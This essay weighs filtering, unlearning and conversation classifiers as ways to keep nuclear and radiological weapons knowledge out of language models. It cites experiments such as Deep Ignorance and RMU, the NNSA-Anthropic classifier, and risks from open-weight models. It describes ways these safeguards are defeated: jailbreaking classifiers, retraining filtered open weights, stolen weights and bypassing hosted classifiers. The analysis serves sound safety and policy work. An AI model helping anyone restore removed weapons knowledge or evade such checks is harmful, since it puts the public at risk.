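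A broad filter would remove more of the information that helps an attacker, but also knowledge that protects people. Doctors need to know what dose a patient received and what it will do to them. Firefighters need to know how to approach a damaged source, and scrapyard workers need to recognise one. Doctors and attackers can both use a figure for the dose that causes injury, and no filter can remove it for attackers only.

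Accidents show what happens when people lack this knowledge. In Morocco in 1984, a worker took home an industrial source that had come out of its container. He and seven others died. In Georgia in 2001, three villagers found two abandoned sources from Soviet-era equipment near a dam, and one of them later died of his injuries. In both cases, people lived or worked beside the sources without understanding what they were. With a competent language model on their phones, someone might have asked sooner, but people have to suspect that something is wrong before they ask, and the Moroccan source had no marking to arouse suspicion.

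Goiânia also shows how few people have the necessary expertise. The IAEA Bulletin records that the agency arranged for American medical experts and monitoring equipment from six countries, and that several governments sent further specialists. A model could help a general doctor realise that an odd burn might come from radiation, which matters in the days before any specialist arrives, but it could not have replaced the specialists or the radiation detectors.

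The case for keeping this knowledge is stronger because fear causes much of the damage from a radiological device. After an attack, many people would want to know whether they were in danger, whether their children should stay indoors and whether the tap water was safe, and many of them would probably ask a chatbot. A model without knowledge of radiation might refuse to answer or, worse, guess, and either could add to the panic. The developer could reduce this risk by connecting the model to official advice, which people should follow in an emergency anyway. Still, a model that retains this knowledge is more likely to explain the advice correctly when someone asks an unexpected question.

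Developers cannot weigh these benefits against the risk very precisely. Nobody seems to have measured how often a language model's knowledge of radiation has helped a patient or an emergency worker, and nobody has observed a radiological attack that depended on such knowledge. But many people have routine, legitimate uses for it, while there are 42 known plots. A broad filter would need to prevent a large share of a rare harm to make up for even a small loss in everyday safety.

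### Securing and replacing sources

Governments can reduce the same risk by guarding radioactive sources better, collecting disused ones, or helping hospitals and laboratories switch to equipment that does not need them. In August 2026, the NNSA (2026) reported that it and the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency had removed a high-risk source from a facility in Guatemala. According to an April notice in a Stimson Center (2026) newsletter, the NNSA had cleared South Carolina of one class of high-risk material, making it the thirteenth US state to be cleared of that class.

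This approach does not depend on what an attacker knows, because even an attacker with an excellent model cannot build a device without a source. It also prevents accidents. According to the IAEA, about two thirds of the incidents in its database probably had nothing to do with trafficking or malice. Locking up or collecting the source might have protected the families in Goiânia, which no filter could have done.

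But progress is slow. IRPA notes that in 2008 the US National Research Council recommended that the government promote lower-risk alternatives to some sources in medical and research equipment. Eighteen years later, the NNSA was still clearing individual states. Poorer countries may find replacement harder, since a hospital that gives up a source needs another machine that treats patients equally well, and the power and maintenance to run it. Better locks also don't protect a source on a lorry, and most recent thefts happened during transport.

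An AI company cannot secure the radioactive sources in a Guatemalan hospital, and the government agencies that can secure them do not choose its training data, so the two measures rarely compete for the same budget. Leaving the data unfiltered does not make any source safer, so the availability of a better measure is not in itself an argument against removal. Where governments have already secured their sources, though, a broad filter could achieve less, because attackers who lack the knowledge would also lack a source. Where governments have not, the developer still has to compare removal with the training and moderation that Amazon used, which took away much less from people who work with radiation.

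## What happens when developers filter or unlearn weapons knowledge

Unlike Amazon, other teams have tried to remove hazardous knowledge, or keep it out from the start, and have measured what remained. Their results bear on two arguments against removal, that nobody can separate weapons knowledge from useful science and that removed knowledge comes back. Almost all the measurements concern biology, chemistry, medicine or computer security, so conclusions about nuclear weapons rest on analogy.

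### Anthropic's CBRN filter

The best-documented filter for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear text is the one Chen and colleagues described in August 2025. They first compared methods of scoring documents, which required examples already labelled harmful or harmless. None existed, so they had language models write some. The models produced the harmless documents by answering ordinary exam questions in chemistry and biology, and the harmful ones by answering questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a public multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge.

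The methods for identifying harmful documents ranged from counting dangerous names in a document to prompting a large model to classify it. The large model did best, with an F1 score of 0.96. F1 combines the share of harmful documents that a classifier flags with the share of flagged documents that are harmful, and a perfect score is 1. Running the large model over a whole training corpus would have cost too much, so the team used a much smaller model that scored 0.94.

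To test the filter, they trained pairs of models from scratch, one on the unfiltered corpus and the other on the filtered one. They drew the filtered corpus from a larger pool so that both models trained on the same number of documents. Otherwise, the filtered model might have done worse just because it had less training data.

On the hazardous questions, the unfiltered model got 33.7 per cent right and its filtered twin 30.8 per cent. Each question had four options, so a model that knew nothing would get about 25 per cent. Chen and colleagues therefore compare only the part of each score above 25:

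$$\frac{30.8 - 25}{33.7 - 25} = \frac{5.8}{8.7} \approx 0.67$$

Filtering reduced the model's advantage over guessing by a reported 33 per cent. The change is small in absolute terms, about three fewer right answers per hundred questions. Each score has a margin of error of 0.4 points, so the reduction could be as low as 25 per cent or as high as 41 per cent if the two errors ran in opposite directions.

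The unfiltered model scored less than nine points above guessing, so the filter had little learning to prevent. It is hard to tell from this result how the same filter would affect a model that would otherwise learn a lot.

The filter did no significant harm to the model's prose, code or general knowledge. Stricter thresholds mainly hurt ordinary chemistry and biology.

A classifier that scored well did not always filter well. Chen and colleagues also added the large model as a second step because it had done best on the synthetic documents, but the two-step filter slightly raised the score on hazardous questions. They suspect that real training documents differ too much from the model-written ones. A nuclear filter could fail in the same way, and its developers would find out only by training a model on the filtered text and testing it.

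### A test with no nuclear questions

Anthropic's filter targeted text about all four kinds of CBRN weapon, but the test covered only some of them. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) names radiological and nuclear weapons among the dangers that prompted the work, but none of the benchmark's three parts covers either. Its 3,668 questions include 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry, with none left over, according to *ICCU* (2026), a paper on unlearning.

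The 33 per cent figure is therefore not evidence about nuclear or radiological knowledge. The filter may have removed most of it or hardly any. The team read samples of the flagged documents and found that they matched what it wanted to remove, but this does not show what the filter missed.

The check for side effects has the same gap, because Chen and colleagues tested harmless chemistry and biology close to weapons science but did not separately test nuclear engineering. They also used MMLU, a general exam with roughly 14,000 questions in 57 subjects. It includes some physics, but a loss confined to a few physics questions would barely change the average score.

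As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a test of how filtering or unlearning affects a model's nuclear or radiological knowledge. Gupta and colleagues did not compare Amazon's model with an otherwise identical model trained on filtered data. Repeating their exercise with such a pair would be an excellent way to fill the radiological half of the gap.

WMDP may lack a nuclear section partly because of how Li and colleagues built it. They did not want to publish dangerous facts, so their experts wrote questions about the precursors, neighbours and components of those facts. At least two experts checked each question, and lawyers reviewed the set for compliance with export controls. The team also withheld 122 biology questions it considered too sensitive. Models scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning, which suggests that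 the public questions are a reasonable stand-in for the sensitive ones.

A similar check for nuclear weapons would need a hidden set of sensitive questions. Some of those would probably be Restricted Data, so only people with clearances could write them or see the results in detail. Researchers could still write a nuclear benchmark from open material, but this secrecy would make it harder to check. Radiological devices have no comparable secrecy law, so the lack of a test for them is harder to explain. Cost is unlikely to be the main reason. WMDP cost over $200,000 to develop, and an AI company or a government could easily afford that plus the training of a pair of small research models.

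A nuclear version should also avoid the original's flaw of having answers that can be guessed without subject knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46 per cent of the biology questions right. A model that has lost its knowledge could still use such patterns to score well above the 25 per cent expected from random guessing.

### Unlearning lowers the score, but may not last

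Li and colleagues built WMDP partly to test unlearning, and published a method of their own, which they first called CUT and later RMU. It works on a model's internal activity, the numbers that pass between its layers as it reads. In the early version, they compared the activity produced by prompts such as "You are a novice at bioterrorism" and "You are an expert at bioterrorism". The difference gave them a direction $h$ pointing from expert towards novice. They then adjusted the weights to make this loss small, averaged over many texts:

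$$\lVert M(x_f) - (M_0(x_f) + c\,h)\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert M(x_r) - M_0(x_r)\rVert^2$$

$M_0$ is the original model's activity and $M$ is the altered model's. The first term pushes the activity on hazardous text $x_f$ towards that of a novice, and $c$ sets how far. The second term keeps the activity on harmless text $x_r$ where it was, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of this term.

The table gives accuracy before and after, in per cent. Guessing gives 25.

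| Model | Hazardous biology | Hazardous cybersecurity | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 65.5 → 29.3 | 42.9 → 24.9 | 58.5 → 57.0 |
| Yi-34B | 76.3 → 30.9 | 45.8 → 29.2 | 72.9 → 69.0 |

These falls are much larger than the one at Anthropic, partly because the models knew far more to begin with. But the overall MMLU score hides some of the damage. Zephyr-7B's scores held up in college biology and computer science but dropped sharply in introductory virology and computer security. Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry, because they were unsure that the added safety would justify the loss of general ability. They might well have had the same doubt about nuclear physics, which many people also use for purposes unrelated to weapons.

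Newer methods reduce this trade-off but don't eliminate it. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports that two aggressive methods lower models' WMDP scores to near chance but substantially reduce their general knowledge. In two larger models, the paper's own method lowers WMDP scores more than RMU does and preserves more general knowledge, though both models still score lower on MMLU than they did before unlearning.

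The more serious difficulty is making the removal last. The Center for AI Safety's announcement, *The WMDP Benchmark*, claimed that unlearning removes hazardous knowledge from a model completely, so that even jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safety training) cannot recover it. The supporting experiment used two questions, each on a different subject. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not prevent someone with an open-weight model from teaching it the material again.

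### What *Deep Ignorance* found

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtering holds up better when someone tries to put the knowledge back. They filtered out text on biology that could be used for both research and weapons. Their strict filter dropped every document with two or more key terms, removing 8.4 per cent of documents in the main stage of training and 9.4 per cent in a shorter final stage. A milder version used a classifier to review the keyword matches in the final stage, and removed 5 per cent of documents there. The team replaced the removed documents with ones that had matched the keywords but passed the classifier, to keep plenty of science in the training data. The filtering took less than 1 per cent as much computing as the training.

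To limit guessing, the team discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a version of the test in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. They showed no loss of general knowledge.

The team then trained the models further on 24,453 documents about the removed subject. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times what the best existing safeguards could withstand. Even further training on harmless encyclopedia text undid circuit breaking, the method that scrambles a network's activity on harmful text, but it did not give the filtered models the knowledge that filtering had kept out.

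O'Brien and colleagues do not claim that this is enough. They point out that someone who can run a hundred steps of training can probably run many more, and that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. They think collecting good text to train on would be harder for an attacker than running the extra steps.

Supplying the facts in the prompt worked much better than retraining. The test used 1,000 questions written from the abstracts of biology papers, asked with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract, but models with circuit breaking often failed even though it contained the answer. The two methods therefore complement each other. However, no model resisted further training combined with the relevant text.

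This experiment tests reading comprehension more than research, because each abstract had been chosen in advance and contained the answer. A person working on a weapon would have to find the right document among many wrong or irrelevant ones, and a model that knows little about the subject might judge poorly which to trust. O'Brien and colleagues add that someone with a search tool could use it without the model, which limits how much the model helps.

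The models were also small, had no chat training and were tested only on multiple-choice questions. The results are strong evidence that filtering can keep a body of scientific facts out of a small model, but weaker evidence about a commercial model that plans, searches and checks its own work.

### Larger models and finer filters

Results from larger models are scarce and mixed. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) cite a study by Wallace and colleagues that found a filter ineffective in gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. Casper and colleagues take this to mean that filtering can work but depends on how the developer does it. Outsiders can rarely check how it was done, because developers seldom publish how much text they removed or how much computing they used to remove it. Some developers don't filter for weapons text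 specifically. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for sexual content and personal data, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms for later.

Filtering could plausibly become either easier or harder as models grow. Larger models may learn a fact from fewer examples, so a few documents that the filter misses could matter more. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether such models need more extensive filtering.

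Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found the opposite trend in models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. They could not train models large enough to have dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. They marked the individual tokens that carried medical knowledge rather than dropping whole documents. In one version, those tokens stay in the model's input, but the model is not trained to predict them. In the other, a blank marker replaces them.

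One study measured the effect of filtering by how much computing an ordinary model would need to do only as well on medical text as the filtered model. It would need about one seven-thousandth of the computing used to train the largest model with blanked-out tokens, and about one thirtieth when filtering was by document. The token-filtered model scored near chance on medical exam questions, got slightly worse at biology, and did not get noticeably worse at other sciences.

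Filtering individual tokens helps because useful and unwanted knowledge often appear in the same document. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents, picked up some basic French from phrases quoted in them. A history of the Manhattan Project might contain a few technical paragraphs among hundreds of pages on politics and people. A token filter could blank out only those paragraphs, whereas a document filter has to keep or drop the whole book.

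The same experiments give the clearest comparison between filtering and unlearning. Rathi and Radford retrained their models on medical text until each matched an unfiltered model. At the largest size, the model unlearned with RMU needed about a thirteenth as much retraining as the blanked-out model, and the gap widened with model size. This fits the view that unlearning mostly hides knowledge, although RMU is only one method and medicine is not a weapons subject.

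A filtered model still has to recognise a dangerous question to refuse it. Rathi and Radford found that models trained with medical tokens blanked out learned to refuse medical questions more readily than the unfiltered model. But the model trained with whole medical documents removed refused harmless questions nearly as often as medical ones. Even the token-filtered models struggled to tell one medical specialty from another. A developer that filtered out nuclear science broadly might therefore find it hard to train a model to refuse questions about weapons while still answering ones about reactor safety.

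### Why Anthropic preferred classifiers

Anthropic did not make filtering its main defence, although its published experiment seemed encouraging. Jerry Wei, who works on misuse safeguards at the company, has since explained why on X. He acknowledged that filtering has an important advantage: if a model lacks knowledge of a subject, the company need not worry that someone will trick it into helping or steal its weights. But he wrote that removing only text directly about chemical and biological weapons had a fairly small effect. Broader filtering gave mixed results, and making it work would probably have meant removing so much biology and chemistry that the model became far less useful to scientists.

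Wei also expected filtering to matter less as models do more of their own research with tools. Anthropic had tried filtering what the tools returned, but this did not give the company enough assurance. Wei preferred conversation classifiers, which Anthropic can update when new attacks appear.

Kyle O'Brien, who led the biology experiments, replied in a personal capacity that outsiders could not judge these findings without more detail. He asked how carefully Anthropic had built its filters, what tests it had used, and whether it had run the experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones. He also asked whether it had replaced the removed documents with harmless ones from the same field. His own team had found that this step prevented most of the damage to a model's ordinary biology knowledge. The team's filtered model scored near chance on WMDP without a notable loss on general biology questions.

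The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. A fall of three questions in a hundred can be both a 33 per cent reduction and a small effect. Wei wanted a model that wouldn't really help someone make a weapon, even with tools, while O'Brien's team measured whether a model had learned certain facts. Wei gave no figures, though his account is probably based on more capable models. Nobody knows how well O'Brien's public figures apply to the models that Wei has to protect.

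O'Brien also suggested that a company could avoid part of the trade-off by training one filtered model for most customers, then teaching a copy the missing material and offering that copy only to registered specialists. Li and colleagues had proposed a similar arrangement for unlearning. O'Brien added that developers of open-weight models cannot rely on conversation classifiers, so the comparison with classifiers does not settle whether they should remove the knowledge from their models.

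Wei was writing about chemistry and biology, and allowed that the balance could differ for other threats, especially where little of the information has legitimate uses. Whether his argument applies to nuclear weapons knowledge depends mainly on how much of that knowledge has legitimate uses.

### Whether a filter could spare useful nuclear science

In the experiments, the damage was greatest in the subjects closest to the target. Unlearning hazardous biology hurt virology much more than college biology, and removing medicine cost a little biology but no other science. If nuclear subjects behave the same way, medicine should survive a filter aimed at weapon design fairly well. Doctors write about doses and images, and seldom about explosives. (A filter for radiological devices is another matter, because much of the text it would target is radiation-safety knowledge.)

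Reactor engineering is closer to weapons work, since they share basic physics and many terms. But US classification rules already publicly distinguish the two. A developer could use that distinction to decide which documents to label harmful, without knowing any secrets.

Text about safeguards and arms control is probably at greater risk, even though its purpose is to prevent weapons. An inspector's manual may describe how a state could divert material so that inspectors can detect it, and a report on treaty verification mentions warheads throughout. A keyword filter would catch both. A classifier could do better if it were trained on many such documents labelled harmless, as O'Brien and colleagues trained theirs on general biology as well as hazardous text. Experts would have to label the documents, and mistakes would harm people with few alternatives, such as graduate students and small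 disarmament groups, who probably cannot train their own models and may not qualify for the specialist version of a commercial one.

The developer also has to decide how widely to filter. Casper and colleagues conclude from current studies that removing a whole field of science or engineering gives durable protection, but removing a niche scientific topic does not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that filtering seems to work better for broad domains than for narrower behaviours. Weapon design is a niche topic within nuclear science, so a filter that spares the rest of the field may be the least effective kind.

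The objection that removing weapons knowledge makes a model less useful is serious, but it may be weaker for nuclear weapons than for biological ones. The laboratory methods that matter for a biological weapon also matter for vaccines and basic research. Detailed text about making a nuclear explosive work has few civilian readers, so a developer could remove it without making the model much less useful. The model would retain the general physics and engineering that a capable reader could build on. The experiments do not show how much this would help someone less capable.

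Knowledge of how to produce fissile material is much harder to separate from civilian nuclear knowledge than weapon design is. The nuclear industry enriches uranium for fuel, and some countries reprocess used fuel, so much of the relevant science has an ordinary commercial purpose. A filter broad enough to remove it would make the model less useful to the engineers and inspectors who work with civilian plants. A sensible filter would leave most of it in, so removal can work much better for weapon design than for production.

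### Search, reasoning and retraining

Even if a perfect filter kept all knowledge of nuclear weapons out of a model's weights, a model with web access could still look up whatever is public. To prevent that, the developer would have to either train the model not to search for this information or monitor what it finds. If either safeguard worked reliably, the filter might add little protection.

Whether removing this knowledge is worthwhile depends on how often the other safeguards fail. If a monitor misses some attempts, a model that has to look up and learn the subject may still help less than one that already knows it. A model without background knowledge would also be worse at spotting errors in public writing about nuclear weapon design. This protection is weaker for radiological devices, because the science is in textbooks and mostly correct. O'Brien and colleagues' open-book result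 is therefore more discouraging for radiological filtering than for nuclear filtering.

A model might also work out missing facts from the physics that remains. The Nth Country Experiment suggests that sufficiently good reasoners can do this with enough time. Casper and colleagues point to studies in which models inferred general knowledge from scattered pieces of their training data, and they leave open whether dangerous abilities could emerge from text that passed a filter. None of the filtering experiments settles this, because they used models with 1.8 or 6.9 billion weights and no training in extended reasoning. Such models are unlikely to rediscover missing facts, so the effects of filtering may look more permanent in them than they would be in a leading model.

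Removing some of the physics too would have the same drawbacks as a broad filter and little effect on a model that can download a physics textbook. But reasoning from first principles takes longer than recall and produces more mistakes, and someone who cannot judge the result would have to trust it. Filtering is more likely to delay a strong reasoning model than to stop it, and nobody has measured the delay.

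Retraining requires access to the weights or to a service that lets customers train the model further. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the main obstacle is finding suitable text. The best text on nuclear weapon design is secret, so an outsider would have to assemble the open literature and judge which parts were right. For radiological devices, retraining on a few university textbooks would restore much of what a broad filter had kept out, and people who work with radiation would have good reason to do it.

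## Government testing, conversation classifiers and the case of open-weight models

Conversation classifiers are the main alternative to removing the knowledge from a model's weights. A company can hardly build a good classifier for nuclear weapons without the government's help, and the government also holds the information needed to judge whether a model is dangerous.

### Why a company cannot grade nuclear answers alone

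Amazon could find experts to grade its model's radiological plans because the science is public. A company that tested its model on nuclear weapon design would have trouble finding anyone to grade the answers. Its own staff could compare them with the open literature, but that literature contains errors, and they would mark a model correct for repeating a common one. People with clearances could recognize those errors, but their grades would also be secret, because telling the company that one answer out of twenty was right would confirm the secret in it.

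Anthropic therefore began working with the NNSA in April 2024. NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming the company's Claude models in a secure environment, attacking them with difficult requests to find weaknesses. Anthropic described the project in August 2025 but did not say what the staff had found, so outsiders do not know how Claude performed.

The NNSA then gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators that help to separate conversations about developing a nuclear weapon from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Officials could write the list at a classification level that allowed them to share it with the company, because recognising a worrying conversation takes less secret knowledge than judging whether an answer is accurate.

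### How well the classifier works

Anthropic's staff turned the list into a classifier. Because the NNSA had to protect its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, they tested the classifier on invented prompts. Anthropic generated hundreds of these from examples the NNSA provided, some concerning and some harmless. The NNSA checked the classifier's results, and Anthropic refined the classifier and repeated the process. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons* puts the number of prompts at more than 300.

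The classifier detected 94.8 per cent of the concerning prompts and raised no false alarms. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* reports that the classifier labelled the other 5.2 per cent as harmless. Overall, it labelled 96.2 per cent of the prompts correctly.

One can work out the mix of prompts from these figures. There were no false alarms, so every error was a concerning prompt that the classifier missed. If $h$ is the share of concerning prompts in the test, then

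$$h \times (1 - 0.948) = 1 - 0.962, \qquad h = \frac{0.038}{0.052} \approx 0.73$$

Nearly three quarters of the prompts were concerning, so if there were only slightly more than 300 in total, about 80 were harmless, which is a small sample. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.7 per cent of harmless conversations would still have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none of the 80.

Such a rate would matter in real use, where almost every conversation is harmless. Suppose that one in 10,000 of the conversations the classifier reads is concerning, and that it wrongly flags one in 100 of the others. The share of its flags that are correct would be

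$$\frac{0.0001 \times 0.948}{0.0001 \times 0.948 + 0.9999 \times 0.01} \approx 0.009$$

or slightly less than one in a hundred. Those two rates are invented, and the real ones may be much better, but false alarms did turn up once Anthropic put the classifier to work. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, it flagged people who were only discussing the news. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless.

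Anthropic also reports that some of its own red-teamers, who did not know about the classifier, sent Claude deliberately concerning prompts during routine testing, and the classifier caught them. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many real attempts the classifier misses. That is much harder to find out because nobody knows how many real attempts there are.

In August 2025 the classifier was still experimental and monitored only a percentage of Claude's traffic. If it checked a tenth of the conversations, it would catch less than a tenth of the concerning ones, however well it did in testing. It also covered only nuclear weapons. A classifier for radiological devices would probably raise more false alarms, because hospital staff have good reason to ask how much radiation injures a person.

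### Khlaaf's objection

Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a background in nuclear safety. According to the institute, she calls Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help anyone build a nuclear weapon "both a magic trick and security theater". She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets.

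There is a strong objection to treating a good result in the NNSA's tests as proof that Claude's safeguards work. Claude might have revealed nothing because it refused, or because it lacked the relevant knowledge. The testers could perhaps tell which, for instance by testing a version without refusal training, but the public cannot.

The objection is weaker against the classifier, because a model can also help with public knowledge or with a document the user pastes in. Even if the model's answers are worthless, the conversation may alert the company that somebody is trying to build a weapon, which removing knowledge from the weights would not do.

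Anthropic's stated reason for the project also partly answers Khlaaf. The company says it needs to watch whether models can provide dangerous technical knowledge as they become more capable, so the classifier makes sense as a precaution even if current models know too little to be dangerous. Anthropic's announcement suggests more than that by saying the classifier "proved its value", but catching the company's own testers does not show that it stopped anyone who could have built a weapon.

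Khlaaf's argument counts equally against filtering for secrets, so both measures have to justify themselves by what they do about public knowledge.

In *Fission for Algorithms*, Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) criticise plans to use language models to draft the documents that nuclear plants need for a licence. The reactor company Westinghouse has already trained a model on its proprietary nuclear data for this purpose. Guerra and Khlaaf argue that attackers could extract plant designs or enrichment information from such systems, and that giving models sensitive nuclear data creates a new proliferation risk.

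The two positions are consistent, because both hold that the danger depends on the data. But the second makes classifiers harder to dismiss, because secrets may not stay out of models for ever. *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*, an article in War on the Rocks by the head of the NNSA, describes a government programme that will use classified data and AI to improve warhead designs. Filtering a public web corpus would do nothing about either kind of system. If an organisation trains a model on its own secrets, its main protection is controlling who can use or copy the model.

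### What developers, legislators and officials look for

Nuclear and radiological weapons have become less prominent in Anthropic's safety policy since the NNSA project began. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary framework that sets out which model abilities call for stronger safeguards. In 2025 Anthropic still had thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, has weapons thresholds only for chemical and biological weapons.

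Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, changed during the same period. In February 2026, the card for Claude Opus 4.6 still had a section on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. By May, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 described the weapons tests as chemical and biological. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, has no heading for nuclear or radiological risk.

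The policy's definition of a catastrophe may explain part of this. It covers only the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and a dirty bomb would do far less harm than that. A nuclear explosion in a city might qualify, but Anthropic may think that a model adds little to the risk while fissile material is so hard to get. Another threshold, for AI that can automate research, mentions weapons development as a field in which fast progress could threaten international security, but the company's tests for that threshold currently cover only research on AI itself.

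OpenAI had already made a similar choice in its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, which listed nuclear and radiological risk as a subject for research rather than a risk to track against fixed thresholds.

Amazon found material uplift only in the radiological domain, which fits these priorities badly. Anthropic's choice is defensible because a biological weapon could kill vastly more people than a dirty bomb, so even a small chance of uplift matters more. That is a good reason to spend more effort on biology, but it does not show that models are harmless in the other fields.

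Legislators have kept the broader list. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, counts expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon as a catastrophic risk if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. A dirty bomb that closed several city blocks for a long clean-up might exceed the damage threshold without killing anyone. The law excludes information that is already public in much the same form, such as the contents of a radiation textbook, but it might cover a model that found the mistakes in someone's plan.

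The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models also names all four kinds of weapon. Anthropic says it deals with such legal definitions in separate compliance documents, so it may still be assessing nuclear and radiological risks even though its scaling policy no longer sets thresholds for them.

The main new federal testing scheme of 2026 covers computer security. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Executive Order 14409 directs national security agencies to build a classified benchmark for the cyber capabilities of AI models. The government can ask participating developers for access to models that meet its threshold, for up to 30 days before selected partners receive them. The order shows that officials and companies can agree on classified tests before release, though it does not replace testing models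 for nuclear weapons knowledge.

The Federation of American Scientists objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outsider to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres act as independent assessors. Testing AI models for nuclear risks has the same problem, because the NNSA supplied the indicators for Anthropic's classifier and then judged whether the labels were right, and few people outside the government could check its work. An independent assessor would need staff with nuclear clearances, many of whom work at the Energy Department's own laboratories, which helped build the classifier.

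### Removal and classifiers compared

Anthropic built the nuclear classifier to monitor conversations. For its most capable models, it also uses classifiers that block dangerous exchanges as they happen. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes these blocking classifiers in detail. They are the better comparison with removal because both are meant to prevent the model from helping, not just to detect a request for help.

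Anthropic publicly challenged people to get a model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons despite an early version of its classifiers. Of the 339 people who succeeded with the first question, four succeeded with all eight, each needing at least 33 hours. Their answers were usually less detailed than those of an unprotected model. Anthropic warns that the classifiers it deployed are smaller and may be less robust. Even so, a good classifier can evidently make misuse slow and frustrating without removing any chemistry knowledge from the model.

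A classifier is also easier to correct than a pretraining filter. Anthropic says it can often adjust a classifier within one to ten days of discovering a weakness, although a fundamental flaw could take weeks or months. If the NNSA noticed a new kind of worrying conversation, it could add an indicator, and Anthropic could act on it while the same model was still in use. A developer that finds a gap in its pretraining filter has to wait for the next model or try unlearning, which may not last.

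Filtering adds no running costs once the model is finished, but a classifier has to read conversations for as long as people use the model, and somebody has to deal with the false alarms. Filtering can still be expensive, because a filter that fails can waste a whole training run, which costs a great deal at the scale of a commercial model.

Classifiers serve specialists better than removal does. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Anthropic relaxes some safeguards on Mythos for people and organisations it has vetted. A company could do the same for nuclear engineers and safeguards inspectors. If it removed the knowledge from the weights, it would have to train and maintain a second model for them. However, someone may abuse or steal an exempted account, and Anthropic pays outside firms to look for signs of stolen credentials.

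How well classifiers protect also depends on how many questions an attacker needs to ask. Anthropic designed its blocking classifiers to stop someone who seeks dozens of answers over weeks or months, and says they protect less well against threats that require only a little guidance. A nuclear weapons project would involve sustained questioning. A radiological device may need only a little guidance, since it is technically much simpler and participants in Amazon's study wrote better plans after a single day with the model. Classifiers may therefore be weakest in the domain with the best evidence of uplift. If so, removing knowledge from the weights would be more useful for radiological devices, but a broad filter would still do just as much harm to people who work with radiation.

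Removal has its clearest advantage over classifiers when someone steals the weights, because the thief can run the model without the classifiers. Anthropic considers theft unlikely because of its security measures. For nuclear weapons, the advantage is also smaller than it looks, because the attackers most capable of stealing a well-guarded model are probably the intelligence services of large states. Those states tend to have nuclear scientists already and would want the model for other reasons. The danger would be greater if they sold the weights or lost control of them.

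### When anyone can have the weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can get them without stealing them and decide whether to run the model with a classifier. This is the strongest argument for removing weapons knowledge from the weights, because the developer can no longer assume that other safeguards are enough.

Classifiers can still cover some use of open-weight models, because many people use these models through companies that run them on their own servers and could add classifiers there. Anthropic planned to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily adopt the tool. If hosting companies did so, they would cover people who lack the skill or hardware to run a large model themselves. These may include many of the untrained people who would gain most from a model's help.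 But an attacker who has a powerful enough computer, or a friend with one, could avoid the hosting companies.

Open weights also change the argument about material for weaker states, though not for terrorist groups. A government with a secret weapons programme could question an open-weight model on its own computers without anyone abroad knowing. A country in Libya's former position might get some real help from this, although it would still face the same practical obstacles.

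The argument from secrecy is just as strong for an open-weight model, since the training corpus is equally unlikely to contain good secret design data, but a mistake would be harder to correct. If the NNSA found that a closed model could reproduce a genuine secret, the company could block the answers or withdraw the model, whereas it could not recall published weights. A developer might reasonably filter out detailed text on weapon design for this reason alone, especially if Zhang and Henderson are right that open weights could count as Restricted Data.

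The premise that removed knowledge comes back is a bigger problem. O'Brien and colleagues' good results on retraining show only how hard it is for the first person to restore the knowledge. Anyone can publish an altered copy of an open-weight model, so the protection lasts only until one person with the skill and the wish to restore the knowledge does so for everyone else.

Restoring weapon-design knowledge to a filtered model could take some time, because secrecy law binds most of the people best able to choose the text for retraining. Knowledge of radiological devices could be restored almost at once. If a university retrained a filtered model to help hospital staff and published the result, it would be doing nothing wrong, but the published model would cancel most of a broad filter's effect for everybody.

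An open-weight developer also cannot make exceptions for trusted users, because it does not know who they are. A small hospital that runs a model on its own machines to keep patients' records private would lose the same knowledge as everyone else. Making two versions, as O'Brien suggests, would help. The developer could publish the filtered model and keep the full one on its own servers, behind a classifier, for vetted specialists. This would work well for weapon design, where few people need the full version, but badly for radiation science, where many do.

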